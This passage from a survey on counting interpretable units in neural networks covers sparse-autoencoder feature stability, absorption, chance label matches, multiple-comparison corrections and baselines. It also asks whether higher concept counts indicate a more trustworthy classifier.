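Training dozens of autoencoders to find the stable features is expensive. Lim and colleagues tested whether measurements from a single run could identify them. For every feature they recorded six statistics:

- how often it is active
- how strong it is when active
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias
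- its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which they call neighbour crowding

They then trained a simple classifier to separate stable from unstable features. At *k* = 64, it scored a randomly chosen stable feature higher than a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 61% using activity alone and 82% using crowding alone.

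Features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought directions in crowded regions could vary more between runs. The matches seem genuine, rather than pairings with just any nearby direction in the other run, because stable features were active on the same tokens as their matches, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. This check covers only the stable features, so it doesn't show whether other runs missed the unstable ones or divided their space differently.

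The classifier also worked on larger models in the same family, scoring 82% on Pythia-410m. On GPT-2 it scored 77%, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's ranges. Without rescaling, it did worse than guessing. The test excluded features that matched in only one of the other two runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

Even when features are ranked well, counting them also requires a cut-off, and the right cut-off changes with training. In the test, 15% of features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. A classifier fitted at the earlier stage scored only 70% at the later one. A reliable count would still require training several autoencoders at least once to calibrate the method.

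### Splitting, absorption and composition

Even features that recur may not correspond one to one with concepts. Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they are unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller ones. They tested the last two properties by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

One dictionary had 1,536 features, of which 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Other features in larger dictionaries were finer versions of existing ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate features for words starting with "L" and words starting with "l" in the language model Gemma-2-2B.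 Whether to count these as one unit or two depends on the purpose of the count.

Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts into single features. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, but each coloured shape then needs two active features. A dictionary with one feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", needs only one active feature. The sparsity rule therefore favours the nine features, although they represent nothing that the six didn't. With ten colours and ten shapes, the feature count could be 20 or 100.

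To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It approximated each direction as a combination of about four more basic directions, drawn from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few others. The basic directions explained 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the features in the larger dictionary were only partly combinations of them. The basic directions also resembled the features of a smaller dictionary trained directly on GPT-2.

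Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a Gemma-2-2B feature that seemed to detect words starting with "S". It was active on most such words, but not on "short", which had a separate feature in the dictionary. The "short" feature's direction contained a component for "starts with S", and it activated about five times as strongly as the general feature usually did. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

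The sparsity rule explains this too. Every time "short" occurs, a word starting with "S" occurs, so an autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by storing both facts in a single direction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this absorption with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not remove it.

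Absorption doesn't necessarily change the total count, but it makes individual units misleading. In a bird classifier, a "bird's head" feature might not activate on woodpeckers because a "woodpecker" feature has absorbed the head. The count would then include a head detector that misses one species for no visible reason. None of these experiments used image classifiers, but image concepts form similar hierarchies, so training for sparsity would favor absorption there too.

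### Interpretable features from random networks

The fact that a feature is easy to interpret does not show that the network learned it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated each feature.

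The scores for random and trained networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. However, the scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. A random network with consistent token vectors preserves some information about which token it has received, and that may be enough to produce features with simple descriptions. Those features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, so the similarity between the two may depend on the type of data.

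Recurrence distinguished trained from random weights better than description scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although the automatic descriptions could still score highly. A count of only the features with good descriptions might therefore include many that did not come from training. Requiring features to recur would have removed most of them in this case.

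### Attempts at stable dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to get a more stable dictionary by pooling the features of several autoencoder runs, removing near-duplicates, and starting a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reproduced the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. Some of its features became less stable during this training, which suggests that less stable directions also help with reconstruction. The total was still 16,384 because the researchers had again chosen that number.

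For vision models, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This prevents an autoencoder from learning directions far from anything the network produces. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version allows small deviations from the averages.

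They applied the method to five vision models: the classifiers ResNet50, ConvNeXt and ViT, as well as DINOv2 and SigLIP, which learn general image features. On DINOv2, with 2,000 features per dictionary, stability across four runs was 0.54 for ordinary TopK autoencoders and 0.93 for the relaxed version. Both reproduced about 89% of the variance. The instability found in language models also occurs in vision models, and constraining the directions seems to reduce it considerably.

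Stability here is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so it doesn't measure the share of features that recur. Fel and colleagues interpret a value of about 0.5 to mean that half the features recur and half are new. But the value would also be about 0.5 if every feature had a partner with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and then no feature would count as recurring at a threshold of 0.7.

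Some of the improvement may come from the method's design. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at a particular cluster centre, not randomly chosen, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. The directions in the relaxed version's dictionary are also more similar to one another than those in the TopK dictionary, which makes high cosines easier to reach. Gerasimov and colleagues report that they could not get competitive reconstructions with the method on language models.

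Fel and colleagues tested more than stability. In ResNet50, they compared the features with the final layer's class directions. With the largest dictionary, the average cosine between a class direction and its closest feature rose from 0.31 with TopK to 0.62 with the relaxed version. They also made collages of four objects and checked whether single features could show which objects were present. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% to 94%. But for this test, they set the dictionary size to the exact number of different objects, between 9 and 20. The result shows that the method can separate known concepts when given their number, but not that it can find that number, which counting requires.

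## Thresholds, chance matches and duplicates

Every counting method scores each candidate unit, for example by IoU or cosine similarity, and counts those that pass a cut-off. The same few errors can occur at this step whatever the unit, and most of the remedies come from ordinary statistics.

### One cut-off or the whole curve

Suppose network A has ten units that score 0.05 and two that score 0.20, and network B has five units that score 0.10.

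| A unit must score above | Count for A | Count for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0 |

A has the higher count at thresholds of 0.04 and 0.15, and B has the higher count at 0.08. All of these counts are correct. The ranking changes because A has many weak units and a few strong ones, while B has a handful of medium ones, and a count at a single threshold doesn't show that difference.

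Bau and colleagues say their qualitative results are insensitive to the IoU threshold. The invented example shows that this may not hold for networks other than the ones they compared, so researchers have to check it for each new comparison.

Plotting the count against the threshold shows whether the ranking of the networks depends on the threshold. If one network's curve is higher everywhere, that network has more units at every threshold. If the curves cross, the ranking changes where they cross. The area under each curve equals the sum of that network's scores, here 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. Comparing areas avoids choosing a threshold but hides any crossings.

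*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), a paper on connections between biological neurons, includes a plot of this kind, showing the number of connections found at error levels from 0.01 to 0.20. A second plot shows how well the connections that pass each level agree with an external benchmark, which helps readers judge whether the connections added by a looser threshold are reliable.

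### Matches that arise by chance

Suppose a layer has 512 channels, none of which detects a real concept. Each channel is compared with 1,000 labels, and each label has an independent 0.1% chance of fitting by accident. The probability that no label fits a given channel is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so about 63% of the channels, or 324, get at least one false label. If each of these keeps one of its false labels at random, the layer ends up with about 277 distinct labels, which are counted as 277 "unique detectors".

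Real labels are not independent. "Dog", "fur" and "animal" tend to fit the same channels, so false matches would fall on fewer channels and the share would be below 63%. The expected number of false matches would still be 512.

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, raise this concern about Network Dissection, whose labels often have small IoU scores. Chance matches are probably less common there than mistakes like labeling a channel that detects horizontal lines "crosswalk", where the label shares something real with the channel's pattern. A rough calculation supports this. A channel's mask covers 0.5% of all positions, so if it fell independently of a concept, the expected IoU would be at most 0.005, an eighth of the threshold.

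Bykov and colleagues' method scores a label by how often a channel is more active on a random picture with the concept than on a random picture without it. The Mann–Whitney significance test then gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no connection with the channel. In one example, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35 and the labels the method chose had p-values below 0.005. But the test is meant for one label fixed in advance, and the method picks the best of 1,473 labels, which are ImageNet classes and broader categories. Among 1,473 irrelevant labels, about seven would get a p-value below 0.005 by chance.

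### Held-out pictures and shuffled labels

One remedy is to choose each channel's label on one set of pictures and test it on another. Each of the 324 channels in the invented layer would then have only one label to test. With a 0.1% chance of an accidental fit, on average fewer than one false label would pass. Oikarinen and colleagues also call for using separate pictures to find labels and to evaluate them.

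*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) and *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) both follow this design. For each proposed label, the researchers download pictures from Google Images, use 80% of them to check the label, and keep 20% for a final test. They confirm the label if at least 80% of the pictures in the first group activate the neuron. For a "crosswalk" neuron, 88.7% did, and 47 pictures remained for the final test. In the 2023 paper, only one neuron failed the final test.

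*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) shows how such checks shrink a count. Of 64 neurons, 32 reached the 80% mark, and 29 of these were also significantly more active on pictures of their label than on other pictures. The checks are still lenient. A neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active on 95% of pictures of snowy mountains, but also on 53% of the others. A significance test can show that a neuron is more active on snowy mountains, but not that it detects them well, and with enough pictures even a tiny difference becomes significant.

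We also can't use held-out pictures to detect an error that is present in both them and the pictures used for labelling. If cats sit in cartons throughout the collection, a channel that responds to cartons but is labelled "cat" will still pass the held-out test.

Gröger and colleagues used shuffling to correct similarity scores between networks, but it can also show how high a label's IoU can get by chance. In this permutation test, the researcher shuffles the concept outlines between pictures and searches all the labels again for the best IoU. The researcher repeats the whole search after every shuffle, so the test accounts for the number of labels. The outlines have to stay in one piece because scattering single pixels would make chance overlap look rarer than it is.

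*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the formula for the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real score) / (1 + number of shuffles)

For example, if the real labels give a best IoU of 0.06 and three of 99 shuffles reach it, p is 4/100. With only 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, which may be too coarse for testing hundreds of channels.

Neuroscientists use the same idea. *INTENSE* (2026) describes a method for finding which features of a mouse's behaviour its neurons respond to. To calibrate it, the researchers pair one mouse's neurons with another mouse's behaviour and count the false matches per 1,000 pairs.

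### Correcting for many comparisons

Even if the p-value for each channel is sound, testing many channels will produce some false matches, and the expected number rises with the number of tests. For example, 80 neurons have 6,320 possible directed connections, and *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* estimates that testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 316 false positives.

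The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With a permitted error rate of 5% and 512 channels, a channel passes only if its p-value is below about 0.0001, and the chance of even one false match in the layer is at most 5%. A permutation test would need more than 10,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among those that pass. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position *i*, that is no larger than *i*/*m* times the permitted rate. Every match up to that position passes. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that this procedure requires positive dependence between the tests, while Bonferroni and the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure hold under any dependence. Benjamini–Yekutieli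 follows the same steps but first divides the permitted rate by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*.

Here are five channels with the invented p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, at a level of 5%:

| Rule | Highest p-value that passes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.045 | 4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.028 | 3 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.001 | 1 |
| Bonferroni | 0.001 | 1 |

The same data give one, three or four units, depending on the correction. The correction doesn't always matter this much. In the experiments of *The Tangled Web They Weave*, changing it did not change which structures passed. For a count, a limit on the false discovery rate is usually the more natural choice, because a reader can tolerate ten false units among 100 if they know there are about ten.

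*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied such a limit to features from a sparse autoencoder on the language model Pythia-70M. The features were tested against a label, whether a film review is positive or negative. Each feature gets an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that imitates its correlations with the other features but has no connection of its own with the label. A classifier then trains on the originals and copies together. If a feature is irrelevant to the label, its copy should get the larger weight about half the time. The number of copies that outweigh their originals by a wide margin therefore indicates how many originals outweigh their copies by that much through chance.

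With a target of at most 10% false finds, 129 of 512 features passed. The target is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 are false. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because a test that limits false finds will miss some real ones, and if two features carry the same information, the classifier may use only one. The copies follow a normal distribution, so they poorly imitate features that are zero most of the time. All the results come from one seed.

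### Choosing the baseline

A statistical correction doesn't help if the baseline for comparison is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis without correction found regions that seemed to respond to emotions. The paper reproduces this effect in the language model BERT with its weights replaced by random numbers. Some components of the activations still correlated "significantly" with the sentiment of film reviews. According to the paper, a correction should remove these correlations.

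Simple classifiers fitted to the layers of the normally trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomly reinitialised networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. As with sparse autoencoders on random networks, the input words alone can supply much of the information, so beating guessing does not show that training the network added anything.

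Each baseline tests a different claim, so a count can exceed one baseline but not another. Shuffled labels test whether a match is more than coincidence, and random weights test whether training produced it. A random rotation, as in Bau and colleagues' experiment, tests whether the match is specific to channels.

### One part, several cells

Another problem is that counts of image regions depend on how finely the grid divides the image. Suppose a photograph is 256 pixels wide and high, and a bird's head fills a block of 48 by 32 pixels. If the layer keeps information about the whole head, the head covers six cells of a 16 × 16 grid and counts as six units. On a 32 × 32 grid, the same head in the same network counts as 24.

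Duplicates can also distort the share of reliable units. In another invented photograph, the six cells of the head are reliable units, while one cell on a branch and one on a leg ring are unreliable. The reliable share is 75% when every cell is counted, but falls to one third when the six head cells are counted as a single part.

When Zhang and colleagues varied the grid for VGG-16 on birds, the student's count grew about eightfold from the coarsest grid to the finest. The count was 16% of all cells on the 8 × 8 grid, 17% on the 16 × 16 grid and 11% on the 28 × 28 grid, so dividing by the number of cells removes most of the growth. However, the ratio of the student's count to the baseline's also depended on the grid, ranging from 1.6 to 1.9.

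Joining neighbouring cells into one region would count the head once, but it would also merge a head with the wing it touches. Network Dissection counts unique detectors, which avoids duplicates among channels, but seven head channels in a layer then add no more to the count than one would.

Duplicates also affect uncertainty, because treating six cells on one head as six independent observations makes the error bars too narrow.

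### Layers and networks of different size

A larger layer has more units that could match a concept, either genuinely or by chance. In the human ratings that Bau and colleagues collected for AlexNet, conv4 has more describable channels than conv5, but they make up a smaller share of the layer's channels (67% against 76%).

Dividing by layer size works for counts of channels but is less suitable for counts of distinct concepts, because these level off as a layer grows. Ecologists who compare species counts from samples of different sizes solve the same problem by drawing random subsamples of equal size. Suppose layer P has 256 channels and matches 45 concepts. Layer Q has 512 channels and matches 60 concepts, 40 of them with one channel each and 20 with four each. A random draw of 256 channels from Q would keep about 20 of the single-channel concepts and about 19 of the others, for an expected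 total of 39. Q therefore matches 15 more concepts than P when all channels are counted, but about six fewer when the two layers are compared at equal size.

For sparse autoencoders, the share of features that pass a test depends on which features are in the denominator. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, and 129 passed, which is 25% of the tested features but 0.4% of the dictionary. The share for the whole dictionary is unknown because the other features weren't tested.

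### Testing the scores themselves

All of this assumes that the score measures how well a label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores with two sanity checks. Both start from a label known to be correct for a unit and make it less accurate. The missing-labels test deletes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it. The extra-labels test adds it to random inputs until twice as many have it. A sound score should fall in both tests. The team ran them on vision and language models, and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

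| Score | Units whose score fell with missing labels | Units whose score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strongly activating inputs that have the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit strongly | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

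To pass, a score needed more than 90% in every test. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1 score, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Most failures came from rare concepts. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, wrongly marking it as present in another 1% still leaves accuracy at 99%.

The first row of the table is the biggest problem for earlier work. Raters who judge whether a label fits a channel's top pictures are measuring exactly this share, and they would give "animal" a perfect score for a channel that responds only to dogs. Bau and colleagues checked their labels this way, as did many after them. The second row is close to the 80% rule for confirming labels with Google Images. A neuron that is active on every picture would pass that rule with any label.

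IoU did well on the sanity checks, which supports Network Dissection's choice of score but not its threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient. In a further test on units with known functions, they measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation came first with 0.88 out of 1. IoU got 0.81, barely more than some scores that had failed the checks.

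The same group followed this up with statistical guarantees. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on how far a measured score can be from its true value for any label in the vocabulary. For IoU, it is

error ≤ √( ln(2*C*/δ) / (2*n*) )

Here *C* is the number of labels, δ is the permitted probability that the limit fails, and *n* is the number of independent examples in which the channel is active, the concept is present, or both. With Broden's 1,197 labels, δ = 0.05 and 2,000 examples, the limit is 0.052, which is larger than the threshold of 0.04. The limit would be 0.030 for a single label and 0.058 for 20,000, so it grows slowly with the number of labels. It is also pessimistic, since the ordinary standard error for a true IoU of 0.04 and the same number of examples is only about 0.004.

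In their simulations, accuracy needed the fewest examples to settle near its true value, although it had failed both sanity checks. A score can therefore be precise without showing whether a label fits a channel. For example, if a channel is active on 5% of inputs, a label that never applies has an accuracy of 95%.

Yan and colleagues also measured how much labels depend on which pictures are used. They used bootstrapping to make 100 new collections, drawing pictures at random with replacement from the original one, so that some pictures appeared several times and others not at all. They then relabelled every neuron on each collection and recorded how often its most frequent label came up.

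| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |

Network Dissection is the more stable method on two of the networks but by far the less stable on ConvNeXt, where it took seven labels on average to cover 90% of the collections. Some of these labels may be near-synonyms, which would matter less. But the list of unique detectors counted in ConvNeXt with one collection will probably differ from the list counted with another, even if the totals are similar.

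For each neuron, the method can also return a set of labels with a guaranteed probability of containing the best one. The guarantee requires the best label to be in the vocabulary and to beat all others by a fixed margin. The proof treats the 100 collections as independent, but they all come from the same pictures. A peculiarity of those pictures could skew the results from most of the collections at once, so the real probability may be lower than the guaranteed one.

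### What a reported count should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers always report the baselines, the uncertainty and the scope of a claim. For a count of concept units, this comes down to five items, filled in here for two invented networks:

| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | distinct Broden labels among 512 channels of the last convolutional layer | the same |
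| Threshold | IoU above 0.04, with the full curve | the same |
| Baseline | 2 with shuffled labels, 11 with random weights | 2 and 13 |
| Uncertainty from the choice of pictures | ±5 by bootstrapping | ±5 |
| Seeds | 5 runs, mean 91, standard deviation 6 | 5 runs, mean 84, standard deviation 7 |

For image regions, the first item would also have to include the grid and any rule for merging cells. The last two items are separate because bootstrapping measures how much the count depends on the pictures, while training with new seeds measures how much it depends on the training run. Bootstrapping takes little computation, since the activations are computed only once. In a test by Yan and colleagues, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time of CLIP-Dissect. New seeds require training the network again, which is probably why so many published counts come from a single run.

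In the invented table, A leads by seven concepts. The standard error of that difference is √(6²/5 + 7²/5), or about 4.1, so the lead is only 1.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With one run per network, the standard error would be 9.2, and B would come out ahead in more than a fifth of comparisons. Seven runs of each network would be enough for a lead of seven concepts to equal two standard errors.

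## Does a higher count show a more trustworthy model?

Even when one network's lead in concepts is too large to be due to chance, someone choosing between two networks still wants to know which one to trust. A trustworthy classifier, for this purpose, keeps giving right answers on pictures unlike those used to train and test it, such as woodpeckers on metal feeders. Papers often state only a conclusion, for example that a high share of task-relevant units indicates a reliable representation. To get from a count to trust, the argument needs four premises:

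1. The count tracks content that the layer has.
2. The network uses that content for its answers.
3. The test for reliable units picks out proper evidence for the class.
4. A network with more such evidence behaves better on new data.

### The case for the argument

The best direct evidence comes from Network Dissection. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports Bau and colleagues' finding that networks with more concept-matching channels also did better on a collection of photographs of human actions. The networks had learned a different task, recognizing scenes and objects, so the count seemed to predict something beyond accuracy on familiar pictures.

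There is also a good reason to expect such a link. Suppose a classifier recognises a woodpecker by its crown, back and beak, and each cue alone gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the cues fail independently, a majority vote among the three is right 90% of the time, and a vote among five such cues is right 94%. If a leaf covers the crown, a network with more cues can still get the answer right from the others.

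In the distillation experiments, students had more foreground units than baselines of the same design and size in 43 of 49 comparisons. People generally regard distillation as an improvement.

Morcos and colleagues criticize the correlation with action recognition because Bau and colleagues compared the absolute number of matching channels across networks with different depths and numbers of channels. If a fixed 40% of channels matched a concept, a layer with 512 channels would have about 205 matches and one with 256 would have about 102. Larger networks also tend to be more accurate, so count and accuracy would rise together even if the matching channels contributed nothing to accuracy. The calculation with three cues also has a weakness, because it assumes that the cues fail independently, while three units that all respond to bark would fail together on a metal feeder.

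### Content that the layer has

The rotation experiment with AlexNet showed that a count of unique detectors measures a real property of a network. However, a higher count does not necessarily mean a more trustworthy network. The original and rotated networks have very different counts, but they give the same answer to every picture and so are equally trustworthy.

A low count is therefore poor evidence against a network. A high count is better evidence that the network has content, although that content need not come from training. Heap and colleagues found easily described features in language models with random weights, and such models are not trustworthy.

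The concept vocabulary is another problem. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that Network Dissection equates matching a listed concept with being interpretable.

### Whether the network uses the content

Adding unused channels to a network can raise its number of unique detectors without changing its answers. Suppose someone adds 50 channels from another bird classifier to a layer, along with the earlier filters they need, and gives them zero weight in every later layer. If each channel detects a new concept, the number of unique detectors rises by 50, but the network's answers stay the same. Interactions computed from the final output would also stay the same, but those computed by attaching a classifier to that layer could change.

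To find out whether a network uses a channel, researchers ablate it, which means that they switch it off and measure the damage. Morcos and colleagues did this for channels and neurons that respond mainly to one class. They measured class selectivity as

(highest class mean − mean over the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean over the other classes)

A channel's selectivity is 0 if it is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one. A channel with an average activation of 3 on woodpeckers and 1 on all other birds has a selectivity of 0.5.

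Selective units seem to matter no more to a network's performance than other units, because removing them did little or no extra damage in three networks. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage than removing others. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later ones. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

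These results apply only partly to counts of concepts. In a bird classifier, a channel that responds to heads would be about equally active for all 200 species. Its class selectivity would be near 0, but Network Dissection would count it as a detector. Morcos and colleagues say they did not test selectivity for features, and that their results may not apply to it.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* confirmed the finding for overall accuracy but also measured the loss in each class. In an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, removing one channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The network distinguishes 365 kinds of scene, so a 23-point loss on one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

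The bed channel was one of many such cases. For more than half of the channels in conv5, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For each class, the researchers also removed the channels that mattered most to it, one after another. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing randomly chosen channels had almost no effect.

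The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage, so the researchers repeated the ablations with randomly rotated directions for comparison. Ablating these did less damage to the worst-hit class than ablating real channels. A channel's concept matches also helped predict which class would be worst hit. A simple classifier given each channel's IoU with every concept correctly predicted that class for 38.7% of channels in networks not used to train it, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

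The network therefore uses many of its concept-matching channels, each for a few classes. But having many such channels doesn't make a network safer. If recognising youth hostels depends heavily on one bed channel, unfamiliar beds could make the network fail on the whole class.

### Training without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablation can't settle the question. It shows only how removing a unit affects a network that has learned to work with it. If several channels carry the same information, removing any one of them does little damage, even when the information is essential.

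One study added a term to the usual classification loss that rewards or penalises the average class selectivity of all channels, and trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting of that term. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it fell only when selectivity dropped further. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2%.

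The networks might have kept the same selectivity in mixtures of channels, which the penalty did not directly target. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers. There, the most selective mixtures had about the same selectivity at every penalty strength. Most concept counts use these late layers, so a network with few selective channels there may still have class information in mixtures.

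*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that studying the class selectivity of single neurons may be misleading. The evidence supports that conclusion well for class selectivity and accuracy. The effect on a concept count is less certain, because Leavitt and Morcos did not measure how many concepts their networks matched.

### Patterns that predict without doing the work

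A unit might be useful as a warning sign even if the network does not depend on it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 270 small transformers that judged strings of brackets. In the training data, every string either had properly nested brackets, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could succeed by checking the nesting or by comparing the two numbers. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of these two kinds.

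The researchers then used strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wrong nesting. Some models rejected them, some accepted them, and a few judged a string by its first bracket alone. The familiar test could not distinguish these models, much as ordinary test photographs can't distinguish a classifier that uses bark from one that uses the bird.

The models' attention heads, which weight the symbols of the input, helped to distinguish the models. In some models, a head's weights on familiar strings differed between positions where more brackets had closed than opened and all other positions. These models usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Yet when the researchers removed some of these heads, the models followed the nesting rule more, so those heads had been reducing the behavior that their presence predicted.

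This is a serious objection to requiring that a network use every unit we count. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that genetics and other sciences rely on correlations of this kind. But the prediction worked because the researchers knew the two competing rules and looked for a pattern related to one of them. They also had many models on which to check the correlation. A total count of units offers neither advantage, since it weights a unit for bark the same as a unit for the crown.

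### Snow, blue eyes and brittle textures

Freiesleben gives a well-known example of a shortcut, a network that separates wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

Suppose a collection has 50 wolves, 48 of them on snow, and 50 huskies, five of them on snow. A network that answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow is right 93% of the time. Assume each snowy picture contains one background unit that strongly favours "wolf". By the correct-class test from 2021, 48 of these 53 units are reliable, or 91%. In a second collection of the same size, five wolves and 48 huskies are on snow. The same network is right 7% of the time, and 9% of the same units are reliable.

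The correct-class test therefore reveals the shortcut only when the photographs include enough huskies on snow, and in that case ordinary accuracy reveals it too. As with bark under a woodpecker, the foreground test rejects the snow, but the test of agreement between networks accepts it if both networks were trained on the first collection.

A feature that is real evidence can also fail the tests. Many huskies have blue eyes, for example, while adult wolves generally don't. If the eyes are clearly visible in only a few photographs, perhaps one network in ten learns to use them. Liang and colleagues' method would then treat the feature as noise unless that network were also the more accurate one, and a feature visible in so few photographs hardly affects accuracy.

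Brittle textures are harder to classify. Freiesleben cites 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues indicating that networks learn both concepts that people understand and predictive textures that people do not use. Ilyas and colleagues call such textures non-robust features, because changes too small for people to notice can reverse what the features indicate. They also argue that different networks tend to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another.

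| Test | Snow behind a wolf | Blue eyes, learned by one network | Brittle texture in the fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies on the foreground | fails | passes | passes |
| Favours the correct class | passes in most photographs of the first collection | passes if the evidence is strong enough | passes on unaltered photographs |
| Shared by other networks | passes if they learned from the same photographs | fails | often passes |
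| Holds up in new photographs | no, if the surroundings change | yes | yes, unless someone or something disturbs the texture |

A brittle texture can pass all three tests and still let an attacker control the network's answer. It is also evidence, because it predicts the class in new photographs of the same kind. Whether to call it reliable depends on the images the network will be given. It may be good evidence for sorting an archive, but may not be for a camera that has a dirty lens or that someone wants to deceive.

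Combining the tests would not fully solve the problem. Counting only units that pass every test would exclude the snow unit, but it would also exclude the blue-eyes unit and keep the texture unit. Counting units that pass any test would include the snow unit again.

### Two distillation results that seem opposed

In 2020, Cheng and colleagues hypothesized that distillation makes a network "learn more reliable visual concepts" and considered the hypothesis verified. A year later, Li and colleagues wrote that a network trained by distillation "encoded less reliable visual patterns". Both papers come from Zhang's group, and without further context, the second statement seems to refute the first.

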